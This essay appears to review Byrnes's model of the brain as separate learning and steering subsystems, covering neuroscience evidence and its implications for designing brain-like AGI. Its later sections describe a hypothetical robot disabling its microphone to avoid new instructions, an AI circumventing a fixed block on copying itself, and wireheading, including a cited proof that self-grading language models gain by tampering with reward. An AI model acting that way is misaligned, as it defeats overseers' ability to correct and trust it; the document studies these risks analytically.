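Byrnes uses the term loosely, for any combination of a predictive model with learning from reward, and the cake example fits it well.

The salt experiment is a weaker example of planning with a learned model, though researchers often cite it as model-based behavior. Nibbling the lever was pointless, because the lever wasn't salty and pressing it had never delivered anything. The rats' sudden attraction to the lever shows that they could revalue a predicted outcome, but it doesn't show that they had a plan for getting it. Byrnes also objects to using one term for both a learned model of the world and an innate rule about salt.

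The reward function also differs from the usual textbook version, r(s, a), which depends only on the situation and the action. In Byrnes's model, reward depends on what the animal is thinking as well. Two salt-deprived rats could sit in the same cage, doing the same thing, and only the one that expected salt would get a positive signal.

In Byrnes's model, a rat gains no net reward by daydreaming about salt, because the reward follows changes in the rat's expectation. Byrnes once described the thought of salt as rewarding in itself, but commenters persuaded him to change this. If the expectation rises from 0 to 0.3 and then to 0.6, the rat gets 0.3 each time. If it then drops the idea, it gets −0.6, which brings the total to zero.

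An engineer could restore the textbook form by including thoughts in the situation s. But the reward function would then have to take the learner's world model as input, and the contents of that model change during learning.

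## Objections to a clean division between learning and steering

If a reward depends on expectations an animal has learned, then the reward depends partly on learning. Byrnes can accept this, because his fixed circuits only take the learned predictions as input. His division is harder to reconcile with findings that some steering areas change with experience and that at least one area on the learning side seems to carry innate reactions. Some neuroscientists also doubt that anyone can assign jobs to separate parts of the brain in this way.

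### Hypothalamic cells that change with experience

Male mice can mate with females and attack other males without training, and a group of cells in the ventromedial hypothalamus controls both behaviors. Byrnes would expect the genome to build such a circuit. In *Social behaviour shapes hypothalamic neural ensemble representations of conspecific sex*, Remedios, Kennedy and colleagues (2017) used a tiny implanted microscope to watch these cells in males that had never mated and had lived alone for at least a month. On each of three days, every mouse received ten short visits, five from females and five from males.

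On the first day, male and female visitors activated many of the same cells, and the mice did little mounting or attacking. By the third day, the responses to males and females were almost uncorrelated. A simple classifier could identify a visitor's sex from the cells' activity with nearly 100% accuracy within three seconds. The separation appeared in five of the seven mice and lasted for months. The other two mice never mounted or attacked.

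Sniffing alone didn't make the cells separate the sexes. Three mice showed no separation after three days in which an experimenter held each visitor by the tail, so the resident could smell it but not mount or fight it. Two of these mice later developed the separation after free contact with visitors. Two inexperienced mice spent half an hour with a female, and their cells separated the sexes a day later. Half an hour with a male had no such effect on two others. In a separate test of behavior, all four males that had spent half an hour with a female attacked a male the next day, while none of eight males without that experience did.

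The imaging groups were very small. Remedios and colleagues also excluded one mouse from the group that met a male because its cells already distinguished the sexes, so sexual experience may not always be necessary for that distinction. And they couldn't rule out that the change originated in areas that send signals to the hypothalamus. If one of those areas is the amygdala, which Byrnes counts as learning tissue, the result would fit his model.

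In 2020, Stagkourakis and colleagues, from the same laboratory, found a change at the hypothalamic cells themselves. Byrnes's example of a circuit that counts the fights a mouse has won comes from this study. Males that won fights on several days in a row became more aggressive, and a connection from the amygdala region to these cells became stronger. Strengthening the connection with light increased the effect of the winning streak on aggression, and weakening it reduced the effect, so the change seems to cause some of the extra aggression. About a quarter of the mice did not respond to the training.

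### A memory that moves into the brainstem

When a patterned screen moves in front of a mouse, its eyes follow, but not quite fast enough, and they follow better with practice. In 2006, Shutoh and colleagues trained mice for either a day or a week and then numbed the flocculus, a part of the cerebellum. The numbing eliminated the improvement in mice trained for a day. It had very little effect in mice trained for a week, whose vestibular nuclei, in the brainstem, had become more responsive. Mice with permanent damage to the flocculus improved much less over the long run.

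So the cerebellum seems to learn first and then train the brainstem, much as the motor cortex trains the striatum in lever-pressing rats. Byrnes usually describes teaching signals from the steering subsystem to the learning subsystem. In these mice the teaching goes the other way, and the finished skill ends up in an area that, on his account, doesn't learn from scratch.

### Settings or learning?

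Byrnes replies in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* that changes like these only adjust built-in behaviors. Chen and Macosko agree, and mention body fat and dominance as triggers. A stronger connection doesn't show whether a circuit is learning from scratch, because the same chemical change could serve a counter in one circuit and a learning algorithm in another. It is more informative to ask how many values experience can adjust, and whether a larger version of the circuit would work better after training.

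The table applies these two questions to five cases. The answers are rough estimates, since nobody has counted the values directly.

| What changes | Values that experience adjusts | Would a larger circuit do better? |
|---|---|---|
| Mice that win fights become more aggressive | Perhaps only one | Hard to say what this would mean |
| Rats that repeatedly run dangerously short of salt develop a greater appetite for it | Perhaps only one | Hard to say what this would mean |
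| A mouse's eyes learn to follow a moving screen | Probably a few, such as how fast the eyes move for a given speed of the image | Probably not much |
| Owls line up their maps of sight and sound | Many | Probably, because it could aim more finely |
| A male mouse's hypothalamic cells come to separate males from females | Anywhere from one to hundreds | Unknown |

The first two cases are Byrnes's own examples, and his reply works well for them. He also discusses how the midbrain lines up its maps of sight and sound so that an animal looks at the source of a noise. He guesses that this might take about eight adjustable values but says he doesn't know the details.

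Research on barn owls suggests that eight values are too few. Eric Knudsen's laboratory at Stanford fitted young owls with prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side. Over several weeks, the map of sound in the owls' midbrain shifted to match. In 2002, Hyde and Knudsen destroyed a small part of the midbrain's visual map in such owls. The corresponding part of the sound map stopped adjusting, while the rest continued. The owl must therefore correct its map piece by piece, which takes many values. The owls seem to be a real example of the gray area between settings and learning, which Byrnes has yet to find. Evolution fixed what they learn, since the map can only line up sound with sight, but the learning is extensive.

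The responses to males and females in Remedios's mice are also difficult to classify. Among the cells that preferred one sex on the third day, a quarter had responded to both sexes on the first day and almost half to neither. This resembles the hundreds of separate changes made in training a neural network, though changing a single value can also alter many cells at once.

Suppose one group of cells responds slightly more to males and another slightly more to females, and each group inhibits the other with strength k. When a male visits, the first group receives an input of 1 and the second an input of 0.8. Their activities, m and f, are

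m = 1 − kf

f = 0.8 − km

If k is 0, then m = 1 and f = 0.8, so both groups respond strongly to a male. If mating raises k to 0.8, m stays at 1 but f drops to 0, so changing this one number is enough to stop the second group from responding to a male.

This can't be the full explanation, because about a tenth of the cells that preferred one sex on the third day had preferred the other on the first. Still, half an hour with a female was enough to cause the change, and the mice that changed all came to make the same distinction, one that evolution would favor. That looks more like an experience triggering a built-in change than like learning from data. A better test would be whether these cells can learn to distinguish visitors by an arbitrary feature, such as which of two artificial scents they carry. Remedios and colleagues didn't try this.

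Byrnes himself has suggested that the steering subsystem may contain a real learning algorithm for avoiding tastes that were followed by illness. He guessed that the brainstem or hypothalamus stores these memories. The decerebrate rats that kept accepting such tastes show that the lower brainstem can't learn this by itself, but the hypothalamus might still be involved. The thalamic rats that learned to repeat a rewarded movement are a further problem for his view.

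Steering areas change too much to be called hard-wired, and Byrnes doesn't call them that. Most of the known changes adjust a behavior that evolution had already specified, so he can reasonably claim that these areas do little open-ended learning, though the claim that they do none is probably wrong.

### Innate reactions to smell that pass through the amygdala

A baby mouse runs from the smell of a fox even if it has never met one, according to the Simons Foundation's *Surprising Codes for Innate Behavior*. If the cortex and amygdala learn from scratch, the smell signal must reach the hypothalamus or brainstem by a route that bypasses them. Byrnes acknowledged this in 2023 in *I'm confused about innate smell neuroanatomy* and asked more knowledgeable readers to help him find the route.

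The best-known route does pass through the amygdala. In 2014, Root and colleagues reported in *The participation of cortical amygdala in innate, odour-driven behaviour* that mice need a pathway from the olfactory bulb, the brain's first relay for smell, to the cortical amygdala for both innate attraction and innate aversion to odors. According to the review *The smell of fear*, silencing this pathway with light reduced avoidance and freezing in response to a chemical from fox odor. Activating cells in the cortical amygdala caused avoidance and freezing much like the chemical did.

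Howe, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Control of innate olfactory valence by segregated cortical amygdala circuits*, traced where the area sends its signals. Cells toward the front send most of their output to the medial amygdala and contribute to aversion, while cells toward the back send most of theirs to the nucleus accumbens and contribute to attraction. Byrnes puts both destinations in the learning subsystem, so these innate reactions seem to depend on two learning areas in a row.

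Evolution may have been able to use this area because smell avoids the problem Byrnes describes for vision, where the genome can't target the cortical cells that will represent a hawk. Each type of smell receptor sends its signals to particular spots in the olfactory bulb. *Human Primary Olfactory Amygdala Subregions Form Distinct Functional Networks* reports that the cortical amygdala preserves some of this layout, whereas cells in the piriform cortex, another smell area, receive signals from all over the bulb. The genome could therefore connect the part of the cortical amygdala that receives fox odor to a circuit for avoidance, which would be much harder in the piriform cortex.

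The activity of these cells is less orderly than their wiring. *Labeled as Innate, but Not Innately Labeled* (2017), a commentary on Iurilli and Datta's recordings from the cortical amygdala, reports that they found no special coding for whether an odor was attractive or unpleasant. The area encodes odors much as the piriform cortex does, and it probably takes part in learned responses too. This makes it look more like an area that learns than a set of innate detectors for particular odors, such as fox. But a mouse that avoids a fox the first time it smells one must have some innate way of linking that odor's code to avoidance.

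Byrnes later added that he might have an answer, and his series now mentions the necklace glomeruli as an apparent direct route to the steering subsystem. This route could carry some innate reactions, but it doesn't explain why silencing the amygdala route weakens them. Perhaps the steering subsystem detects the fox through the direct route and within seconds teaches the amygdala to recognize the smell. Silencing the amygdala route would then weaken a mouse's later reactions but not its first. Experimenters could test this, but there is no particular reason to expect that result.

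The steering subsystem is still involved in fear of predators. *Olfactory instruction for fear* (Canteras, Pavesi and Carobrez, 2015) reviews work on a small part of the hypothalamus and a part of the periaqueductal gray that influence both innate fear of cat odor and learned fear of the place where an animal smelled it. Researchers can teach an animal to fear a smell by chemically stimulating either area in place of a real threat. This is good evidence that steering areas supply a teaching signal for fear, as Byrnes claims, regardless of where the brain first recognizes the predator.

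Byrnes should probably concede the point about the cortical amygdala. He already says that minor exceptions wouldn't surprise him, such as a small cluster of cells on the learning side that produces a useful behavior without learning it, and the cortical amygdala fits that description well. His claim that the whole amygdala learns from scratch is probably false, but his argument about which cells the genome can target still holds.

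### Loops that cross the boundary

The neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa makes a more general objection in *The Entangled Brain* (2022). He argues that behavior comes from networks spread across the brain, in which one area contributes to many functions and each function needs many areas. The cortex and the structures beneath it constantly exchange signals, so he thinks it is a mistake to look for a single place that produces an emotion or a decision.

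Paul Cisek, who studies decision-making, reaches a similar conclusion from evolution in *Resynthesizing Behavior Through Phylogenetic Refinement* (2019). He argues that categories such as perception, decision and action come from the history of psychology and may not match how brains work. He instead describes the brain as a set of feedback loops that control an animal's interactions with its surroundings, and he argues that evolution gradually extended and specialized these loops. "Learning" and "steering" could likewise be categories from engineering that don't fit the brain. Byrnes cites the same paper as evidence that the earliest vertebrates already had a pallium, but having a pallium alongside steering regions doesn't show that the two had separate jobs.

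Suzuki, Pennartz and Aru add an anatomical argument in *How deep is the brain?* (2023). Many models treat the cortex as a tall stack of stages, each passing its results to the next. But every cortical area, including those at the bottom of the stack, exchanges signals directly with structures beneath the cortex. Their "shallow brain hypothesis" is that the brain does much of its work in these short loops, in parallel. Many of the loops go through the thalamus or the striatum, which poses little problem for Byrnes's division. Connections to the superior colliculus matter more because they link the two subsystems directly.

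A small calculation shows how far this objection goes. Let x be the activity of a steering area, y the activity of a learning area and s a signal from the senses. Each area influences the other:

x = s + ay

y = bx

Substituting the second equation into the first gives x = s/(1 − ab). If a and b are both 0.5, x is about 1.33s. Halving either one reduces x to about 1.14s, and cutting either connection reduces it to s. Since the same damage to either connection has the same effect on x, Pessoa is right that it makes little sense to ask which area is responsible for x. But we can still ask whether experience changes a, b or both, which is mainly what the distinction between learning and steering is about.

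Learning is harder to assign to one subsystem when it changes a connection between the two. Winning fights strengthens a connection from the amygdala region to the hypothalamus, and that connection could be assigned to either subsystem. Byrnes reasonably remarks that such labels are a little arbitrary, but this also means that connections of this kind can't be evidence for his division.

The entanglement argument rules out any claim that the hypothalamus produces shame or curiosity by itself. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that learning is concentrated in some parts of the brain, provided that most of the changes from learning happen within those parts and not at their borders.

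### What would count against the model

Each of these exceptions could be reclassified. We could move the cortical amygdala to the steering side, as Byrnes did with the pallidum in 2024. We could treat the vestibular nuclei as an extension of the cerebellum, which sends signals directly to them. And we could call the change in Remedios's mice a setting. Any one of these moves might be justified, but if we reclassify every exception, no experiment can refute the model.

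Byrnes proposes a test. Whenever the cortex, striatum or cerebellum does something useful, he asks how it learned to do so and what signal it learned from. If nobody can find an answer, the hypothesis is probably wrong. This is a good way to generate research questions, but it is a weak test because an inventive theorist can nearly always think of an answer.

The following observations would be stronger evidence against him:

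- Cells in the hypothalamus or brainstem learn an arbitrary distinction, such as one between two artificial scents, while the learning subsystem is inactive and can't learn it for them.
- A newborn loses a useful behavior when researchers silence part of its cortex or striatum, before it has had any chance to learn that behavior.
- Cortical cells with the same genetic marker respond to the same meaningful thing, such as a face, in every newborn animal, and trigger a suitable reaction.
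- Animals find something rewarding the first time they encounter it, and this depends on the cortex but not on any steering circuit that could detect it.

Newborn Virginia opossums would be good subjects for the second test. They are born after only 11 to 13 days of gestation, yet they climb into their mother's pouch and latch onto a teat. Byrnes thinks the hypothalamus and brainstem might control all of this. He points out that infant rats without a cortex appear to suckle normally. This is encouraging for his model, but those rats still had a striatum and cerebellum.

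These tests will settle little unless researchers fix the boundary before they see the results. They could draw it by cell type, then separately measure how much each area learns. Chen and Macosko list the olfactory cortex among the learning centers, and mouse atlases group the cortical amygdala with it. With this boundary, the innate reactions to smell would count as a failed prediction. A few such failures in small areas would be tolerable, but the division would no longer be useful if they turned up in many large areas.

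### A graded version, and when engineers need the strict one

A graded version of the model fits the evidence better. It rates each area on how much of its adult usefulness is present before experience and how much the area can then change with experience. Most of the cortex, striatum and cerebellum would be low on the first and high on the second, and most of the hypothalamus and brainstem would be the reverse. The cortical amygdala and the owl's midbrain maps would be high on both, which the strict version doesn't allow. In the graded version, motivation comes mostly from the steering side, with possible contributions from elsewhere.

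For some purposes in AI design, it doesn't matter which version is true of the brain.

| Goal | Does it need the strict version? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the reward function separate from the learner | No | Engineers can write the two as separate programs |
| Start the learner with random weights | No | This is also a choice, though learning may take longer if a real cortex has a head start |
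| Reach general intelligence by copying only the learning algorithms of the cortex and striatum | Nearly, for those areas | The copy would lack any innate content that turned out to be essential |
| Give an AI human social motives by copying circuits from the hypothalamus and brainstem | Yes, as far as motives are concerned | The copy would lack any part of those motives that depends on innate circuits elsewhere |

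Engineers can therefore impose a division that evolution did not, by putting the reward function in a file that training never modifies. They would then have to do without the adjustments that experience makes to an animal's steering circuits, or write rules for those adjustments themselves.

A strict division would also make the brain a less reliable guide. The human brain proves that general intelligence is possible with a blurred boundary between learning and steering, but a system with a sharp boundary might not do as well. AlphaZero has a sharp boundary and plays superhuman chess, but one short rule is enough to define reward in chess.

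## Which parts of such an AI would be written and which learned

Engineers who keep the reward function separate from the learner still have to decide what else to write themselves and what to leave to learning. If they followed Byrnes's model, the parts of a robot with a brain-like AGI would divide up roughly like this:

| Part | Counterpart in the brain | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rules, network layout, and settings such as learning rates | Innate learning algorithms and large-scale wiring | Engineers write it |
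| World model | Mostly the cortex | The AI learns it |
| Critic and other thought assessors | Striatum and parts of the amygdala | The AI learns them, but engineers choose which signal each one predicts |
| Plans, skills and habits | Cortex and striatum | The AI learns them |
| Reward function | Hypothalamus and brainstem | Engineers write it |
| A few fixed reactions, such as cutting power to an overheating motor | Reflexes | Engineers write them |

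An AI needs far fewer fixed reactions than an animal, because it has no heartbeat to regulate and no reason to fear spiders.

A written part can include a trained network. If the reward function has to detect whether someone is speaking, for example, the easiest way is to train a small network on recordings, freeze it, and let the reward function use its output. Byrnes once described the part that judges an AI's plans as a fairly simple program written by people. A commenter expected it to contain a complicated network trained to recognize patterns, and Byrnes was open to that. The network would still count as steering as long as the AI's own experience never changes it.

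### The genome as source code

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes compares the genome to the code for an AI that learns to play Pac-Man.

| Human intelligence | Artificial intelligence |
|---|---|
| The genome | All the code for training and running the Pac-Man player |
| Learning within a lifetime | Training the player |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained player |

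Evolution doesn't appear in the table because engineers take its place. Animals can't genetically pass on what they have learned, but engineers can copy a trained program. A brain-like AGI would therefore only have to learn from scratch once, and every copy could start with what the original had learned.

Some people who work on AI safety expect AGI to come about in a way that looks more like evolution. An automated search would do most of the design work and produce a program that is intelligent on its own, while the programmers had little idea how it worked. The search would have found the learning algorithm and the reward function together, tangled up in one black box. Byrnes thinks this is unlikely, for several reasons:

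- Engineers who imitate nature don't usually imitate evolution. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds, but they didn't breed flying machines.
- People invented the well-known learning algorithms. Automated searches mostly adjust settings, such as the number of layers, in programs that people designed.
- Automated search is best for programs that are cheap to run but too complicated to write by hand, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms are the opposite. They rely on a few general principles, and a single run can keep a supercomputer busy for weeks.
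- A black box would run far more slowly, because neither programmers nor their software tools could see what to speed up.

The time and money needed for testing are a serious obstacle. If each candidate took a week to test, testing a million of them one after another would take about 19,000 years. Engineers could run many tests at once, but they would have to pay for all that computing.

The historical argument is weaker, because AI researchers have often done better by replacing human design with learning. In Asterisk, Marblestone recalls Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" of 2019, that simple general methods with huge amounts of computing power and data beat hand-crafted ones. Byrnes can reply that people still wrote the general methods. Language models such as GPT-3 are a harder case for him, because he admits that GPT-3 in a sense learns things in its earlier layers and uses them in later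 ones, and that training produced this ability without anyone designing it. His argument therefore depends partly on his doubt that this kind of learning is enough for AGI.

### Three kinds of innate drive

Byrnes sorts the drives that engineers might put into an AGI's steering subsystem into three groups.

| Group | Examples | Do humans have them? | Would an AGI have them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for general intelligence | Curiosity, and perhaps attention to people, language and technology | Yes | Yes, or it wouldn't become an AGI |
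| Other human drives | Compassion, guilt, a sense of fairness, hunger, disgust | Yes, though their strength varies | Only if someone works out how they work and developers include them |
| Drives that no animal has | Increasing a bank balance, inventing a better solar cell | No | Whichever ones developers choose |

Byrnes expects developers to invent new drives because doing so is the obvious approach. A researcher who had to build a money-making AI would probably write a reward function that checks the bank balance. Byrnes thinks this would work well until the AI became clever enough to borrow money or hack the bank's website. Unless developers make a deliberate effort, he expects AGIs to have curiosity and some invented drive, but no compassion.

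### What curiosity does for a learner

A learner that rarely gets a reward has little to learn from. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, a player has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring any points, so a program that moves at random almost never scores. Researchers made progress by also rewarding programs for finding something new.

A simple curiosity reward is the error in the world model's prediction, since a large error suggests there is something to learn. But a robot with this reward might sit in front of a screen showing random static, because it could never predict the next image. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) describes a reward designed to avoid this:

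1. The world model predicts what will happen next, and the program measures the error.
2. The world model learns from what actually happened.
3. The program measures the error again and trains a second network to estimate how much error remains after learning. This network is also called a critic, although it predicts errors instead of future rewards.
4. The reward is the error from step 1 minus the critic's estimate.

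The numbers below are only illustrative. They assume that an inexperienced critic guesses 0.3 for everything.

| What the robot observes | Error before learning | Critic's estimate | Curiosity reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static, at first | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Static, after many viewings | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| A new room, at first | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| The same room, after many visits | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

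The static attracts the robot at first, but as the robot watches, the critic learns that the error won't go away, and the reward disappears. With the simpler reward, the robot would have kept receiving 1.0 for as long as it watched the static. Engineers can write the whole rule in a few lines, but what it rewards at any moment depends on what the AI has already learned.

Byrnes thinks an AGI needs innate curiosity only early in training. Once it knows a lot about the world, an AGI trying to invent a better solar cell will look for new information because it has learned that information helps. Engineers could then switch off the curiosity reward. He wants this for safety reasons, since an AI that values novelty for its own sake might resist people who gave it dull work. However, nobody has tested the idea on an AGI, and in his own model the habits that curiosity had already produced wouldn't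 vanish as soon as the reward stopped.

Curiosity also doesn't determine what an AI will be curious about. The AI could keep finding patterns in the shapes of clouds and ignore people. Byrnes therefore suggests a drive to attend to human activity and language, like the one he thinks the brainstem gives newborns. A rough speech detector would be enough, and engineers can already build one. The drive might be unnecessary if engineers chose the data themselves, as they do when they train a language model on text.

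### Whether intelligence needs social instincts

Byrnes counts social instincts among the drives an AGI could do without. His main evidence is people he calls high-functioning sociopaths, a couple of whom he has known well. They understood language, mathematics, science and other people, and could carry out elaborate plans, but ethical considerations didn't motivate them. He says we would certainly call an AI with the same abilities an AGI. He adds that people with autism or schizophrenia also have general intelligence, although their social drives differ from most people's and from each other's. He guesses that people with typical social instincts are slightly underrepresented among the most brilliant scientists.

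This is good evidence that someone can be very capable without much compassion, but much weaker evidence that intelligence can develop without any social drives. Byrnes himself says sociopaths have some social instincts, since they would rather manipulate people than toys. He thinks all these groups have the same innate circuits but at different strengths. Autism is also a poor example of missing social motivation, because many autistic people want close friendships. Another of his cases, a patient known as SM, has no amygdala and hardly any negative social emotions. But he counts the amygdala as part of the learning subsystem, so her case doesn't show what happens when someone lacks the innate drives.

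All these people also grew up among others with ordinary social instincts. Parents talked to them, teachers explained things, and earlier generations had written the books they read. A child with weak social drives can benefit from everyone else's. Byrnes notes elsewhere that children who grow up without human contact end up badly impaired, although most were presumably born with normal drives.

An AI could benefit from people's social instincts in the same way. Byrnes points out that early humans gained nothing from sharing ideas unless others were already listening, and had no reason to listen until others had ideas to share. Engineers don't have this problem because human culture already exists. So even if humans needed social instincts to create that culture, an AI might not need them to learn from it. It would still need some reason to pay attention to people, which is why Byrnes tentatively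 includes attention to people and language among the essential drives. Whether that counts as a social instinct depends partly on the definition. His claim is convincing for compassion and guilt, but not for every kind of interest in people.

### How short the list of drives could be

The hypothalamus and brainstem would be very hard to copy, given their thousands of specialized cell types. Byrnes and Hawkins both argue that engineers can skip most of that work. Much of the circuitry does jobs that an AI doesn't have, such as swallowing. Engineers would need a short list of drives and the brain's main learning algorithms, which Byrnes thinks are much simpler than the knowledge they produce.

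Byrnes mentions a man who holds down a job without a cerebellum, and people born without one hemisphere of the cortex, to show that general intelligence doesn't require the whole brain. But these people are missing parts of the learning subsystem, so their cases don't support his argument about leaving out parts of the steering subsystem. Nobody can live without a brainstem, so there are no comparable patients to show which of its drives a person needs to become intelligent.

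Marblestone suspects the list may be long. He returns to his 2016 idea that evolution gave the brain many training signals in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Adam Marblestone*, and compares these signals to a lot of computer code that generates a curriculum. If he is right, an AI with only curiosity and a speech detector might learn very slowly, or never learn some important things.

Byrnes says he doesn't know which drives are essential. A competent researcher might find a working set after a couple of tries, he says, or the problem might be extremely hard. He has some evidence that simple training signals can achieve a lot, because GPT-3 learned a good deal about the world just from predicting text. But people wrote that text, and their drives influenced what they noticed and thought worth writing down, so GPT-3 may have benefited from a curriculum that nobody had to program.

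Engineers could look for the shortest workable list of drives by starting with one or two and adding more when the AI fails to learn. It would be hard to tell why it failed, though, since the cause could be a missing drive, a poor learning algorithm or too little experience.

### LeCun's fixed cost and trainable critic

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a similar division in his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The AI he describes would minimize a cost, whereas Byrnes's would maximize a reward. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes the cost as a single number that measures the AI's discomfort. One part, the intrinsic cost, is hard-wired and measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to a robot. The other part, the critic, is trainable and predicts future values of the intrinsic cost.

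The design also has a perception module, a world model, a short-term memory, an actor that chooses actions, and a configurator that sets up the other modules for the task at hand. In lecture slides, LeCun (2022) shows how the system plans:

1. The actor proposes a series of actions, a₀, a₁ and so on.
2. The world model predicts each new state from the previous state and action: sₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ).
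3. The cost module scores every state, and the scores add up to C(s₀) + C(s₁) + … + C(s_T).
4. The actor changes the actions to reduce the total, then carries out the first one or the first few.

The system can also train a simpler network to choose the actions that planning found best. It can then act without planning, much as a person does out of habit. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) contrasts the design with ordinary reinforcement learning. The system can improve a plan without trying it out, because the cost function is known and the system can calculate how a small change in an action would change the cost.

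LeCun's intrinsic cost corresponds to Byrnes's reward function, but LeCun compares it to the amygdala, which Byrnes assigns to the learning subsystem. LeCun also says the intrinsic cost must never change, to keep the AI from drifting toward bad behavior, yet he lets the configurator adjust it for different situations. If the configurator learns, learning can influence the intrinsic cost.

A more important difference is where the fixed part gets its information. In LeCun's design, the intrinsic cost receives a description of the world from the perception module, or a predicted one from the world model. For a robot's "hunger" or "pain", engineers could connect the intrinsic cost to sensors for battery charge and excessive force. But LeCun also wants the robot to feel good when it perceives joy in nearby people. If the robot has to learn the concept of joy, engineers face the same problem that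 Byrnes's thought assessors are supposed to solve for the genome with "colleague". LeCun could use a separately trained joy detector, but the robot would also seek whatever the detector mistook for joy.

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes complains that LeCun's paper gives only brief, vague ideas for the intrinsic cost, without even a sketch of the code. He says nobody yet knows how to write an intrinsic cost that would make an AI kind or controllable.

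LeCun and his collaborators have since worked largely on the learned parts. *Einstein World Models* (2026) cites two of their systems, LeWorldModel, which learns a world model from pixels, and Causal-JEPA, which learns one by intervening on its internal representations of objects. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026), Dupoux, LeCun and Malik argue that AI models still can't learn the way humans do. They propose one system that learns by observing and another that learns by acting, with internally generated control signals that switch between them. Those signals fill part of the role of Byrnes's steering subsystem, since they determine how the AI learns at each moment, but what the AI should care about is a separate problem.

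### Hawkins and the cortex without an old brain

Hawkins, who shares Byrnes's view that goals and intelligence are separate, concludes that intelligent machines are unlikely to turn against people. In his book *A Thousand Brains*, he compares the neocortex to a map, which can help you reach a place but has no wish to go there. A machine with an artificial neocortex would likewise have no goals unless its designers deliberately added them. He asks why anyone would design a machine that accepts one request and ignores all later ones. Such a machine would also need to control much of the world's communications, production and transportation to be a real threat. He adds that engineers can build in safety features, like the system that brakes his car when it detects an obstacle.

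Byrnes replies that nobody plans to build a neocortex by itself. Hawkins wants robots to build a settlement on Mars, and he acknowledges that they would be useless if they just lay around in the sun. The robots therefore need a steering subsystem to judge their plans, and whether they are safe depends on what engineers put into that subsystem.

Byrnes explains how an AI could come to ignore requests even though nobody wrote a rule telling it to. Suppose a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee, and it predicts that its owner is about to ask for tea instead. If it hears the new request, it won't fetch the coffee, so its current reward function gives that outcome a low score. A plan to switch off its microphone scores higher, so the robot chooses that plan.

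Byrnes favors safety features but doubts they would be enough. Engineers could, for example, write a fixed reaction that stops an AI from copying its own code. But that reaction would be a simple program, and a far more intelligent learner with a reason to copy itself would look for ways around it. He would include it anyway, because it could prevent accidents while the AI was still immature.

Byrnes is right that we can learn little about a working robot from the harmlessness of a map. But his coffee example doesn't answer Hawkins's point about resources. The damage the robot could do depends on its abilities and what it can access, and the two-subsystem model doesn't determine either.

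Engineers could instead build only the map and use it as a tool. Byrnes liked this idea for a month or two but came to doubt that such a system would be very capable. Solving a hard problem involves choosing which thoughts to pursue and when to give up on an approach, and he thinks people learn to do this through reward. Prediction alone can't teach it, because a thought such as "I'll try another approach now" comes true whenever the system acts on it, whether or not it was a good idea. He accepts that someone may find a way to do without rewards and doesn't want to discourage people from trying.

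## How the design differs from end-to-end training on a fixed objective

Byrnes doubts that a system trained only to predict could solve hard problems. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, start out with exactly that kind of training, and a single rule adjusts every part of them. In end-to-end training, all the parameters of a system change together to improve one objective. Let θ be the full list of parameters and L(θ) a number that measures how badly the system is doing. Each training step makes the change

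θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where η is the learning rate and ∇L(θ) lists how quickly L would rise if each parameter went up slightly. In an image classifier, for example, the layers that detect edges and the layers that tell cats from trucks all change to reduce the same error in the final label. The objective is fixed if the rule for computing L stays the same throughout training.

### What the difference is, if both objectives are fixed

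At least in Byrnes's model, the genome's reward function is fixed too, so having a fixed objective doesn't distinguish the two designs. Even a rat's innate rule about salt never changes, because the body's need for salt is one of the rule's inputs.

There are four real differences:

- **Separate signals train separate parts.** The world model learns from errors in predicting the senses, the critic from reward prediction errors, and each thought assessor from its own steering signal.
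- **Reward depends on more than actions and their results.** It also depends on the state of the body and on what the agent is thinking.
- **The learner's updates never reach the steering circuits.**
- **Fixed reactions can act without the learner.**

Separate training signals matter because some parts of the system have to predict accurately even when a wrong prediction would bring more reward. The assessor that predicts a salty taste learns only from whether salt arrives. If it learned from the animal's overall reward instead, a salt-deprived rat's assessor would learn to predict salt all the time, because that prediction raises the reward, and the innate rule about salt would become useless.

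Fixed reactions matter least for AI, since engineers can add an emergency cutoff to any system, however they trained it. Keeping updates away from the steering circuits becomes important when the part that evaluates behavior is itself a network that can learn. Otherwise it may seem trivial, because no amount of training lets a chess program change the rules of chess.

### Why the judge needs protection

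Byrnes explains the separate update rules in evolutionary terms. An animal needs an actor that makes plans and a critic that scores them. Both work better if they can learn, but they need different update rules because the actor has to learn to get higher scores and the critic has to learn to give more accurate ones. If the actor's rule could also adjust the critic, the easiest way to get higher scores would be to make the critic always give the highest score.

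Suppose the judge scores a plan as J = 0.5q + b, where q is the plan's quality, from 0 to 1, and b is an adjustable number inside the judge. Both start at 0. Gradient ascent on J alone, with a learning rate of 0.1, adds 0.05 to q and 0.1 to b at each step. After 10 steps J is 1.25, of which b contributes 1. After 100 steps q has reached its limit of 1, but b has risen to 10, so even a worthless plan would score 10.

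If the judge learns by its own rule, b ← b + 0.1(T − J), where T is how well the plan turned out, then b falls whenever J is too high. The planner can then raise its score only by finding better plans.

AI researchers call this kind of tampering wireheading, after experiments in the 1950s in which rats with electrodes in their brains kept stimulating themselves instead of looking for food. Byrnes accepts that people can wirehead to some extent, but he thinks a theory of the brain has to explain why it doesn't happen to everyone, permanently, within minutes of birth.

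### Language models that grade themselves

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) prove that tampering earns more reward than honest work whenever tampering is possible. Suppose an agent can always get the maximum reward of 1 by tampering, while honest work earns at most r < 1. Each step into the future multiplies a reward by γ. Tampering forever is worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). Working honestly once and tampering from then on is worth at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least 1 − r, so tampering is better however much the agent values the future.

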